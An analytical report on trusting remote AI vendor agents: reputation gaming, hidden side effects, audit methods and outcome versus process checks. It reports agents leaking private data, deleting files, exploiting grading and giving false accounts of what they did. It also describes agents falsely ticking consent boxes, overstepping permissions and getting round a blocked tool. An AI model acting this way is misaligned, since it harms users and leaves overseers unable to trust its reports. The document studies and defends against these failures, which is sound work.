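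Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, so that anyone who takes a new name is penalized. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are penalized too. A new AI vendor might pay its dues by accepting small orders, low prices or frequent audits.

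They also consider an entry fee, which makes new names expensive but keeps out honest people who can't afford it. Another alternative is for a trusted body to issue each person a single permanent pseudonym for a given market, without revealing who they are. For AI vendors, company registration might serve a similar purpose, though a company's owner could register another one.

One person can also use many names at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a large network without a central authority has practically no way to prevent this. A network could ask every identity to solve a hard puzzle, but a participant with 50 times the minimum computing power could pass as 50 people. If the network tests identities at different times, a single computer can pass as any number of people by solving the puzzles one after another.

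Letting members vouch for one another doesn't solve the problem. If a network admits anyone with three vouchers, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit an unlimited number more. A web of trust for AI agents is open to the same attack unless some members have reliable proof of identity. *AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage by capping the total trust that honest agents extend to any group, no matter how many false agents the attacker adds to it.

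### Bought praise

For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers paid people for good reviews, and tracked about 1,500 of the products. After a seller started recruiting reviewers, the product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews nearly doubled.

Sellers who recruited fake reviewers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the reviews. But in March 2020, Amazon unexpectedly deleted a large number of reviews. Sherry He and colleagues compared sellers who recruited reviewers just before or during this purge with those who did so at other times, and estimated that the fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

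When the recruiting stopped, ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the share of one-star reviews rose from about 8.5% to more than 13%. Real customers had noticed that the products were poor. Customers of an AI vendor can correct its rating in the same way if they find that companies in the table don't exist, but perhaps not if the vendor has leaked their data.

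### A record built on easy work

A seller can also earn good ratings honestly on trivial sales and then use them to win large ones. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007) describes a study by Jennifer Brown and John Morgan, who found 6,526 eBay listings in the second half of 2005 that seemed to exist only to generate feedback. More than 80% offered an item at a fixed price of one cent, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale after fees.

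One seller posted 304 such offers, at a net loss of $87.64. When his feedback score reached 598, he began selling plots of land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. His feedback had been 100% positive until then, but none of the land buyers left a positive rating. That doesn't prove fraud, but the buyers could learn almost nothing about the land from his earlier small sales.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This is dangerous because, by Klein and Leffler's condition, a vendor whose reputation is worth $300 has reason to protect it on a job where cheating saves $100, but not on one where cheating brings in $20,000.

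Even without any bad intent, a mixed record can mislead. Suppose two vendors have each done 1,000 jobs:

| Vendor | Address lookups | Certificate checks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 950, with 99% right | 50, with 60% right | 97% |
| D | 200, with 99% right | 800, with 85% right | 88% |

Vendor C has the better score, but vendor D is much the better choice for checking certificates.

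### The first public registries for agents

*ERC-8004* proposes a standard for recording the identity and reputation of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The standard is meant to extend A2A by helping agents choose partners they have never dealt with. It defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores ratings, each a number with up to two labels. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as repeating a job. According to the proposal, outside services are likely to turn the ratings into scores.

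The first two registries went live on January 29, 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every entry on three blockchains up to May 13 and found no confirmed use of the validation registry on the main networks by then.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
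| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without a payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. That doesn't prove that one person controlled them, since a company could fund genuine customers' accounts. But other evidence also suggests that few ratings came from customers. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment in USDC, a digital dollar, that agents there normally receive through x402.

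The standard stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around this with a new account. It also lets reviewers use any scale. Some ratings run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while some record revenue in dollars, and the registry's own summary function can average them together. A single rating can therefore move an agent's average anywhere. If *n* ratings have an average of *s*, a new rating of

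*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *ns*

brings the average to *t*. For an agent with nine ratings that average 70, one rating of 270 produces an average of 90. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that to zero.

With ratings capped at 100, the first agent would need 18 perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent has so few ratings that it would need only one more. A rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. The sums at stake were therefore still small, but a rating doesn't cost more when an agent takes on larger jobs.

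### A record from an older model

An agent's identity under ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can sell, along with the agent's ratings. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a rated agent may not produce the same results after a sale. Results may also change without a sale if the vendor openly updates the agent's model, secretly substitutes a cheaper one, or changes the agent's instructions or data sources.

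Even a small update can make a vendor's record misleading. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 exploited the grading far less often than Claude Fable 5, although the test conditions differed. A record from before that update would have made the new version look worse than it was, while a record from before a bad update overrates the vendor.

The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied displays a worker's score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. This helps with gradual changes, but a model can change overnight, and a six-month score is slow to reflect that. If a vendor does the same number of jobs each month and an update raises its failure rate from 2% to 10%, its six-month average a month later is only 3.3%.

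The alternative is to start a new record with each version. If the old version completed 500 jobs without a failure, its failure rate was below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. After 20 jobs without a failure, the new version's rate could still be as high as about 14% at the same confidence level. To learn more quickly, the purchasing agent could send both versions the same few hundred known rows, if the vendor still offers the old one.

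If ratings reset with each update, a vendor could abuse this by announcing an update whenever its ratings fall. The record should therefore list results on each kind of task under the version of the agent that produced them, but list refused refunds, false claims about sources and data leaks under the company, where they remain after an update.

### Independent tests

An independent tester gives every vendor the same tasks and knows the answers, so it can count mistakes that buyers would miss. For example, Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly on the AA-Omniscience test and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The first figure below is from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

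| Model | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Buyers might give better ratings to a model that guesses more. Suppose a supplier table includes 100 expiry dates that the remote agent can't find. An agent that guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would enter 59 wrong dates and leave 41 cells blank. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate, it would enter 4 wrong dates and leave 96 blank. A buyer that doesn't check the dates sees only the blanks, so it may prefer the table with 59 wrong dates.

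These percentages don't measure how often a model is wrong overall, because a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess on. They also describe models alone, not a vendor's agent that can look up a register. A delegator would want the tester to give the whole agent a similar task that includes some companies whose certificates it can't possibly find.

Tests have weaknesses that ratings don't. A vendor may recognise the test, or tune its agent to the published questions. The tester also sees only the tasks it chose, while customers send thousands of real orders and learn whether the vendor answers their questions or corrects mistakes. A marketplace could combine tests and ratings by paying a tester to place disguised orders with known answers.

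### Making a record more reliable

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a real interaction, such as a completed payment. This would exclude most of the ratings they found, but not those of the eBay land seller, whose one-cent sales were real. Weighting ratings by the value of the job, as the labour market does, would have made his 598 points worth only a few dollars. A vendor could still place large orders with itself and get back everything except the marketplace's commission. If the commission is 5%, faking $10,000 of sales costs $500, so a $10,000 sales record is credible only for jobs where the vendor would gain less than $500 by cheating.

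They also suggest using the median rating, which one extreme value can't move far, and limiting the influence of all accounts that share a source of money. Reviewers could put up a deposit and lose it if a dispute shows their rating was false.

A new vendor could post a bond in place of some of the low-paid work it would otherwise do to build a reputation. At 5% interest, tying up $2,000 costs an honest vendor $100 a year, which may be less than it would lose by charging low prices for months. The bond has to grow with the size of the job, or a vendor could still build a good record on small orders and then cheat on a large one.

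The most useful record for the supplier table would cover only register lookups by the agent's current version. Someone other than the buyer should grade a random sample of those jobs, so that the result doesn't depend on which buyers complain. Such a narrow record leaves less evidence for each score. A vendor with 1,000 jobs spread over ten task types and two versions has an average of 50 in each group, and 50 clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The purchasing agent may therefore also have to use results from similar tasks, giving them less weight.

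Some faults appear months after a buyer has left a good rating. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer revoke a rating and post a new one, while the old rating stays visible, marked as revoked. If the manufacturer discovers that a certificate was false, which it may never do, it can warn later buyers this way.

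## Side effects that the returned work does not show

A false certificate is at least there in the table for someone to find. A side effect may not be. It is a change or disclosure that the agent causes and the task did not call for, and the table can look the same with or without it. Who could notice a side effect depends on where it happens:

| Where it happens | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
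| The delegator's own systems | The agent has a login to the purchasing system and deletes old supplier records | The manufacturer, if it looks |
| Other people's systems | The agent emails suppliers in the manufacturer's name | The suppliers, who may not complain |
| Copied or disclosed data | The agent passes the confidential supplier list to a subcontractor | Perhaps only the sender and the recipient |

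Side effects can seriously harm outsiders. *AI Safety* (2026) describes AI agents that mistook real systems for part of a cybersecurity exercise and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Disclosure is the hardest side effect to notice, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

### Identical tables from different runs

Suppose a remote agent can fill an order in two ways. Both return the same 1,000 rows, but one also forwards the confidential list. A check of the table alone has the same input in both cases, so the table is equally likely to pass. If 2% of runs leak the list regardless of how good the table is, the chance of a leak is still 2% after the purchasing agent has confirmed every row or compared the table with a second vendor's.

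If careless agents are more likely both to return a bad table and to leak the list, a good table is weak evidence that the agent did not leak it. For example, if 2% of agents leak the list, and 80% of those agents return a good table compared with 95% of the others, the chance that an agent with a good table leaked the list is 1.7%.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested pairs of agents on tasks involving invented private data, and recorded the messages between the agents as well as the final answer. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), the messages disclosed private data but the answer did not. The paper also describes a scheduling agent that sent another agent a patient's complete medical record, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

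El Yagoubi and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and half of their scenarios included an attack. They also counted any unnecessary detail that one agent sent the other, even though both belonged to the same system, so their figure is not the rate at which data reached outsiders. But if the second agent belonged to a subcontractor, the same message would disclose data to another company.

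### VeriHarm-Bench

Side effects are easier to measure in coding tasks, because a researcher can inspect the whole computer afterwards. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has two hidden tests for each task, one for whether the agent did the task and one for whether it caused a particular harm. Doing both counts as "harmful success".

In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of `file2.txt` to `file1.txt` and renumbers the lines. Running the script repeatedly must not add the same content twice. An agent met this condition by emptying `file2.txt` after the merge, which left nothing to add the next time. The task test passed because `file1.txt` had the right lines, but the harm test showed that the user's `file2.txt` was empty.

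Chen and colleagues built the benchmark as follows:

1. They took 200 harmless programming tasks that already had tests for correctness.
2. A language model made a small change to the instructions, leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion. It also wrote a test for one harm that the user wouldn't want.
3. An agent tried the changed task. Unless it completed the task and caused the harm, the language model revised the instructions and the harm test, making up to five attempts in all.
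4. This produced 1,046 cases of harmful success. Two language models scored their quality, and the best 150 became the benchmark.

They then tested four stronger models that had played no part in building it:

| Model | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
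| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

A delegator who ran only the task tests would have accepted 95% of the work, and in 61% of the accepted cases the agent had also caused the harm. About half of the benchmark's harms involve deleting or emptying files. Others involve loosening permissions, as when an agent let every user of a computer change some files because the instructions asked for "no access issues for teammates".

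These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because every task in the benchmark had already led another agent to cause harm. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 tasks, and the majority judged four invalid. But each harm test checks for only one harm in the final state of the computer, so it would miss any other damage, or a permission that the agent loosened and later restored.

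*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower rates, although its tasks also contained traps, such as the only backup of some passwords among files to tidy up. Agents went beyond the task in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model and the product built around it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products and was lowest in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. A test of one product is therefore weak evidence about another vendor's agent, even if both use the same model.

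When Qu and colleagues removed the paragraph of the order that stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1%. A delegator can include such a paragraph in every order with almost no effort.

### Harm that people noticed late or never

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files on their users' computers. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report made clear whether the user had noticed, 83% noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never. Most of the unnoticed cases were thefts of passwords or keys that security researchers reported.

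People rarely report harm they haven't noticed, so the true share of unnoticed harm could be much higher than 8%. But that figure may include attacks that researchers only demonstrated, so it isn't a reliable lower limit. These users also had the damaged files on their own computers, where harm is easier to notice than when a remote agent causes it elsewhere.

The agents' own accounts were little help. Where their reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. The damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable in 40% of cases.

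Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 problem reports about coding tools. They rated the severity of 326 as high or critical. Agents destroyed data or code in 134 cases and exposed secrets in 44. In 86 cases, an agent claimed without evidence to have taken an action, such as undoing an unauthorised change.

None of these counts gives the chance that a particular order will cause harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Of these, 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. The researchers warn that such a catalogue can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many failures never became public.

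### Comparing a system before and after

If the remote agent works inside the manufacturer's purchasing system, the purchasing agent can hash every record before the work starts and again when it ends. Any change that the order doesn't explain may be a side effect. The purchasing agent should keep the first set of hashes where the remote agent can't alter it.

The comparison has to cover everything the remote agent could reach. Programmers often rely on Git, which records the history of a project's files. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which often contain secrets. An agent can also delete or overwrite Git's history. In 42% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the harm reached beyond the project.

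Someone also has to decide whether each change was wanted. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a list of its changes after each command and holds them back until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it saw the changes but thought they were normal. In one of these, a command copied a program's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for an ordinary step in releasing software. The user could still have rejected the change, but only if they recognised the mistake.

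Comparing a system before and after a remote agent's work doesn't show what the agent read, what it changed and then changed back, or any damage it did on other people's computers. If other people used the system in the meantime, the purchasing agent also has to separate their changes from the remote agent's.

### Reading access logs and bills

An access log can show what the remote agent read. The manufacturer can create a separate login for each order, so its own system records which files each login opened. If the task needed 50 records and the login opened 5,000, the manufacturer has good reason to question the vendor. But the log can't show where the contents of the confidential list went after the agent opened it.

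A log can more easily prove that something happened than that it didn't. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. A single email without a valid approval disproves this. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent record, made at a point every such email must pass through, and an approval for each email. If a needed record is missing, the claim remains undecided. Digital signatures can protect the entries in a log, but they don't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

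The manufacturer can therefore use its mail server to confirm that the remote agent emailed suppliers from a company account, but not to rule out that the agent also sent emails from an account belonging to the vendor.

A bill is another record that the agent doesn't write. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small database in Microsoft's cloud. The agent chose one that cost $375 a month and duplicated other services, and it gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A spending alert set at $50 would have exposed the problem within about four days. Bills don't show side effects that cost the delegator no money, such as most disclosures.

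### Planting marked records

The manufacturer can make a leak easier to detect by adding false entries to the list before sending it. Each entry has an email address that appears nowhere else, so a message to that address suggests that someone has used the list. If every vendor gets different false entries, the address also shows whose copy leaked.

Security specialists call these entries honeytokens. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes a related method in which a website stores false passwords beside the real ones and raises an alarm if a thief tries to use a false one.

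*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of detecting a thief who picks one entry at random. With *m* real entries and *k* false ones, it is

*k* / (*m* + *k*)

multiplied by the chance that the alarm works. If the list has 200 real suppliers and 10 false ones, someone who contacts one company has a 4.8% chance of choosing a false entry. Someone who contacts 50 has a 94% chance of choosing at least one, by the same calculation as for a random spot check.

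The formula fails if the thief can tell which entries are false. An invented supplier is easy to recognise, since anyone can check the company register. The manufacturer could instead use a dormant company that it owns, or arrange with a real supplier to create an address for this one copy of the list.

Marked records also don't reveal a leak if a competitor reads the list to learn where the manufacturer buys its parts but never contacts anyone, or if the recipient gets only a summary. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, searching for planted markers raised no false alarms, so an alarm is strong evidence of a leak. But the search found only 8% of the leaks, because only some of the private data carried markers and most leaks were paraphrases. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the list is safe.

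### Asking third parties for receipts

The services that an agent contacts can also report what it did. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello for this. For the supplier table, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the remote agent a signed access token that contains the manufacturer's public encryption key.
2. The agent presents the token when it uses a service, such as a company register.
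3. The service writes a receipt with the time, the type of action and hashes of the data that went in and came out. It encrypts the contents so that only the manufacturer can read them, and signs the receipt.
4. The service adds the receipt to a public log, where the manufacturer can find it.

The vendor can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key. But it can avoid leaving one by using a service that doesn't issue them. An agent that logs in without the token also leaves no receipt for the manufacturer, because the manufacturer's key is in the token. A service could also conspire with the vendor. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

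The purchasing agent can now do something simpler and ask some of the companies in the table whether anyone has contacted them in the manufacturer's name. If the remote agent wrote to 50 of the 1,000, asking 60 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of those 50, assuming that all the companies asked reply and remember any message.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Before the work starts, the delegator can make many side effects impossible or easy to reverse. These limits work even if the delegator never learns what the agent did, whereas the threat of an audit doesn't deter a leak that no audit can detect.

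The most effective limit is to withhold data that the task doesn't need. Instead of sending its list of 200 current suppliers, the manufacturer could order 1,200 rows and remove those suppliers itself. At $1 a row, the 200 extra rows cost $200. If sending the list carries a 2% risk of a leak that would cost $50,000, the manufacturer avoids an expected loss of $1,000.

If an agent has to change data, it can work on a copy. The purchasing agent then compares the copy with the original and transfers only the changes it wants. In the merged-file example, the user would still have had `file2.txt`. A copy doesn't protect the contents from disclosure, so the purchasing agent should first remove anything the remote agent doesn't need, such as suppliers' bank details.

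The manufacturer can make some actions reversible. The remote agent could mark a supplier record as inactive instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. A payment is harder to reverse, so the manufacturer can require approval for each one and give the agent a payment card with a low limit. Access to secrets also needs approval beforehand, because once the agent has read a secret, nobody can ensure that its vendor no longer has it.

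Asking for approval works only if people read the requests. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval contributed to the problem. In 31, the request didn't make the effects of the action clear. A request to "run setup.py" gives a person little to judge, unlike a request to pay $400 to a named company.

Fewer requests to the user can also be enough. YoloFS lets an agent work freely inside a project, where the user can undo its changes, and prompts the user when the agent tries to access files elsewhere. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often.

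Written instructions can't replace these limits. In 221 of the 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed, the agent broke an explicit instruction. Blocking one tool may not be enough either, because Zhong and colleagues describe agents that couldn't open a file with their usual tool and read it with a typed command instead. The system that holds the data therefore has to refuse the request however the agent makes it.

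A delegator can limit only the access that it grants. The remote agent may also have access to the vendor's email accounts, money and logins, and the vendor has to restrict that access. The delegator can ask for attestation that the restrictions were part of the program that ran.

Some tasks also need the confidential data. To have a remote agent renegotiate its current contracts, the manufacturer has to reveal its suppliers and prices. It could divide the list among ten vendors, but if each has an independent 2% chance of leaking its part, the chance of at least one leak rises to 18%. The expected share of the list that leaks is still 2%. Dividing the list helps only if losing all of it at once is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth.

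## What seeing the process would add

The manufacturer could drop some of these precautions if it could watch the remote agent work. Vendors have commercial and legal reasons to refuse, and they would charge for access if they agreed. The purchasing agent therefore needs to know what it would learn from watching that it can't learn from the table.

### The argument that outcome checks are enough

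The manufacturer wants a table of suppliers and has no use for the steps that produced it. If the table is good, the manufacturer seems to have everything it paid for. This argument has four premises:

1. Everything the delegator cares about shows in the outcome.
2. The delegator can judge the outcome before it has to act on it.
3. The vendor can't get bad work past the check.
4. Good outcomes so far predict good outcomes later.

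If premises 1 to 3 hold for a delivery, the delegator can accept it without knowing how the vendor made it. The delegator needs premise 4 only if it wants to check less next time or has to commit to a vendor before seeing the work.

The argument works for a matrix product because the delegator cares only whether the numbers are right, Freivalds's check is quick, and the vendor can't predict the coin tosses. The delegator can also check every product, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's record. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a list of changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through an account.

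### Where the premises fail

The supplier table is a counterexample to premise 1 if the remote agent leaked the confidential list, because the table looks the same with or without the leak. A defender of outcome checks could reply that the leak is an outcome too. That saves premise 1, but premise 2 then fails, because the purchasing agent has to judge every consequence of the job, including what a competitor now knows.

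Some duties don't depend on consequences. If an agent shares a patient's records without asking, it has wronged the patient even if the patient would have agreed and no harm follows.

Premise 2 also fails when the outcome arrives late. Suppose the manufacturer orders a forecast of which of 1,000 suppliers will go bankrupt within three years, and has to sign contracts next month. If 2% of suppliers go bankrupt each year, the manufacturer will see about two bankruptcies before it signs, too few to tell skill from luck. A record of the agent's work could show immediately whether it had read the companies' accounts. If the agent is about to do something irreversible, only someone watching can stop it.

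Agents that fit their work to the tests break premise 3. Hidden tests and random samples help, but only with what they cover. If a vendor knows that the purchasing agent checks rows against the company register, it has little reason to be careful with certificate dates, which aren't in the register.

For premise 4, suppose 99.5% of certificates last three years. The remote agent finds each issue date and adds three years instead of looking up the expiry date. About 5 expiry dates in 1,000 are wrong, so this table and the next ten meet the purchasing agent's standard. Then one issuing body shortens its certificates to two years, and the remote agent gets the expiry date wrong for every new certificate from that body. A list of the pages it opened would have exposed the shortcut in the first order.

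Buyers of physical goods already pay for evidence about process. The manufacturer's suppliers, for example, may hold ISO 9001 certificates, which cover how a company manages its work but don't guarantee any particular part.

### When another signal has value

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström considered an employer who sees the result of someone's work but not the effort behind it. Luck also affects the result, so paying by result penalises some people who worked hard. Holmström showed that the employer gains from using a second signal, such as evidence about the process, whenever it carries information about effort that the result doesn't, even if the signal is noisy.

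Suppose 20% of vendors are careless. The purchasing agent's check passes 95% of careful vendors' tables and 60% of careless vendors' tables. The agent can also get a reliable record of the register pages that the remote agent opened. This record is complete for 98% of careful vendors' jobs and 10% of careless vendors' jobs. Within each group, whether the record is complete is independent of whether the table passes the check. In the table below, *L* is how many times as likely the evidence is from a careless vendor as from a careful one.

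| Check | Record | *L* | Chance that the vendor was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Not available | 0.63 | 14% |
| Pass | Complete | 0.06 | 2% |
| Pass | Has gaps | 28 | 88% |
| Fail | Not available | 8 | 67% |
| Fail | Complete | 0.82 | 17% |
| Fail | Has gaps | 360 | 99% |

A record of the process can show that a vendor was careless even though its table passed. It also helps careful vendors, because a table that fails despite a complete record probably came from a careful vendor who had bad luck.

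In a version of Holmström's model with two levels of effort and a delegator who is indifferent to risk, the best payment *w* satisfies

1/*u*′(*w*) = λ + μ(1 − *L*)

Here *u*′(*w*) is the value to the vendor of one more dollar when it already receives *w*. The positive constants λ and μ are set so that the vendor is willing to take the job and do it carefully. A vendor that dislikes risk values each extra dollar less as its pay rises, so the payment should fall as *L* rises. The evidence affects the payment only through *L*. If the vendor writes its own log and describes careful work every time, the log doesn't change *L*, and the delegator should ignore it.

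Holmström's model treats the signal as free, but a vendor will charge for a record. Suppose accepting a careless vendor's table costs the manufacturer $500 on average, and refusing a careful vendor's table costs $200. Refusing tables that pass the check but have gaps in the record saves about $54 per order by avoiding careless work and loses about $3 by rejecting careful work, so the record is worth up to about $51 per order.

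In the theory, outcomes are enough if the vendor is indifferent to risk and can pay for any harm it causes. The delegator can then make the vendor bear the full gain or loss from its work, which gives it every reason to take care, and a record of the process adds nothing to its incentives. This doesn't work if the vendor's liability is capped below the harm it could cause.

### Work that nobody measures

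Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) extended the theory to people with several tasks. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect things the test doesn't measure, such as creative thinking. A vendor faces a similar choice between accuracy, which the purchasing agent can check, and confidentiality, which it mostly can't.

If the delegator can measure only accuracy, the best bonus for an extra unit of effort on it is

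bonus = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²*c*)

An extra hour on accuracy is worth *B*₁ to the delegator, and an extra hour on confidentiality is worth *B*₂. Each extra hour on accuracy takes *k* hours away from confidentiality. In the denominator, *r* is the vendor's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and *c* is how steeply the vendor's costs rise as it works harder on accuracy.

Suppose the measurement has no noise, an hour on accuracy is worth $100, and an hour on confidentiality is worth $150. If each extra hour on accuracy takes half an hour from confidentiality, the best bonus is $25 an hour instead of $100. If each extra hour takes 40 minutes, the best bonus is zero, and the manufacturer should pay a flat fee.

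This assumes that the vendor does some work on confidentiality without being rewarded for it. If it does none, a bonus for accuracy can't reduce that work.

Seeing the process lets the delegator measure more of the work, but a vendor can adapt to those measurements too. If the purchasing agent pays for each register page opened, the remote agent can open pages without using them. Keeping the record of the process as evidence for audits is safer than paying by the page.

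### Judging the same runs by outcome and by procedure

Researchers who have full records of an agent's steps can count how many good outcomes hide a broken rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this for τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The benchmark grades mainly by whether the database ends in the right state. Cao and colleagues also asked whether the agent:

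- obeyed the company's rules
- described those rules correctly
- did what it said it had done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and the setting.

GPT-5 judged the conversations, although it was also one of the three agents under test. People checked a random sample of 150 of its judgments and confirmed 134. They then reread all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. This shows most of the flags were right, but not how many violations GPT-5 missed.

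Cao and colleagues counted all violations equally, so a misquoted rule counted as much as a forbidden refund. Some violations were clearly serious, such as when Mistral-Large-3 invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. A customer would have seen these statements but could not have told that they were false.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to look for violations. On a later version of τ-bench, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a perfect score. People checked 13 of the violations it reported in one part of the benchmark and found no false alarms.

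Many of these violations were trivial. The most common, with 449 instances across Claude's runs, was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. In 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, which matters only if the answer might be wrong. In seven instances, another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without first confirming who the customer was, which is much worse.

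In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) turned 47 real cases into simulations in which an agent helps a patient get care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. A program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, judged each action as it happened. It checked whether the agent had permission, whether the agent had evidence for the facts it used, and whether the case prohibited the action. A language model translated the agents' requests into actions, so translation errors were still possible.

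Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, of which 921 reached every required outcome. Of those 921, 254 (28%) broke a rule. The share rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. In 164 of the 254 runs, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Most permission failures across the benchmark concerned the patient's consent.

In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his doctor's office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent ticked a box stating that he had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, though it had never asked him. It then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic he hadn't approved and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case included the false statement, and an outcome check would have passed them all.

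The table shows how the rankings change when an agent also has to follow the rules. The shop figures come from Cao and colleagues and the patient figures from Vasudevan and colleagues.

| Setting and model | Reached the outcome | Also followed the rules | Share of successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Shop, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Shop, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
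| Patients, Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Patients, Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Patients, GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |

A delegator that looked only at outcomes would choose Opus 5 over Grok 4.6 for the patients' cases. Both were equally likely to do the whole job properly, but Opus 5 was about twice as likely to return a successful result that hid a violation.

A vendor could save money by making its agent reason less, and a client who checked only outcomes would notice only a small decline. Vasudevan and colleagues set Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to do as little reasoning as possible. The share of runs that reached the outcome fell from 52.5% to 44.0%, but the share that did so while following the rules fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. The proportion of successful runs that broke a rule therefore rose from 16% to 61%.

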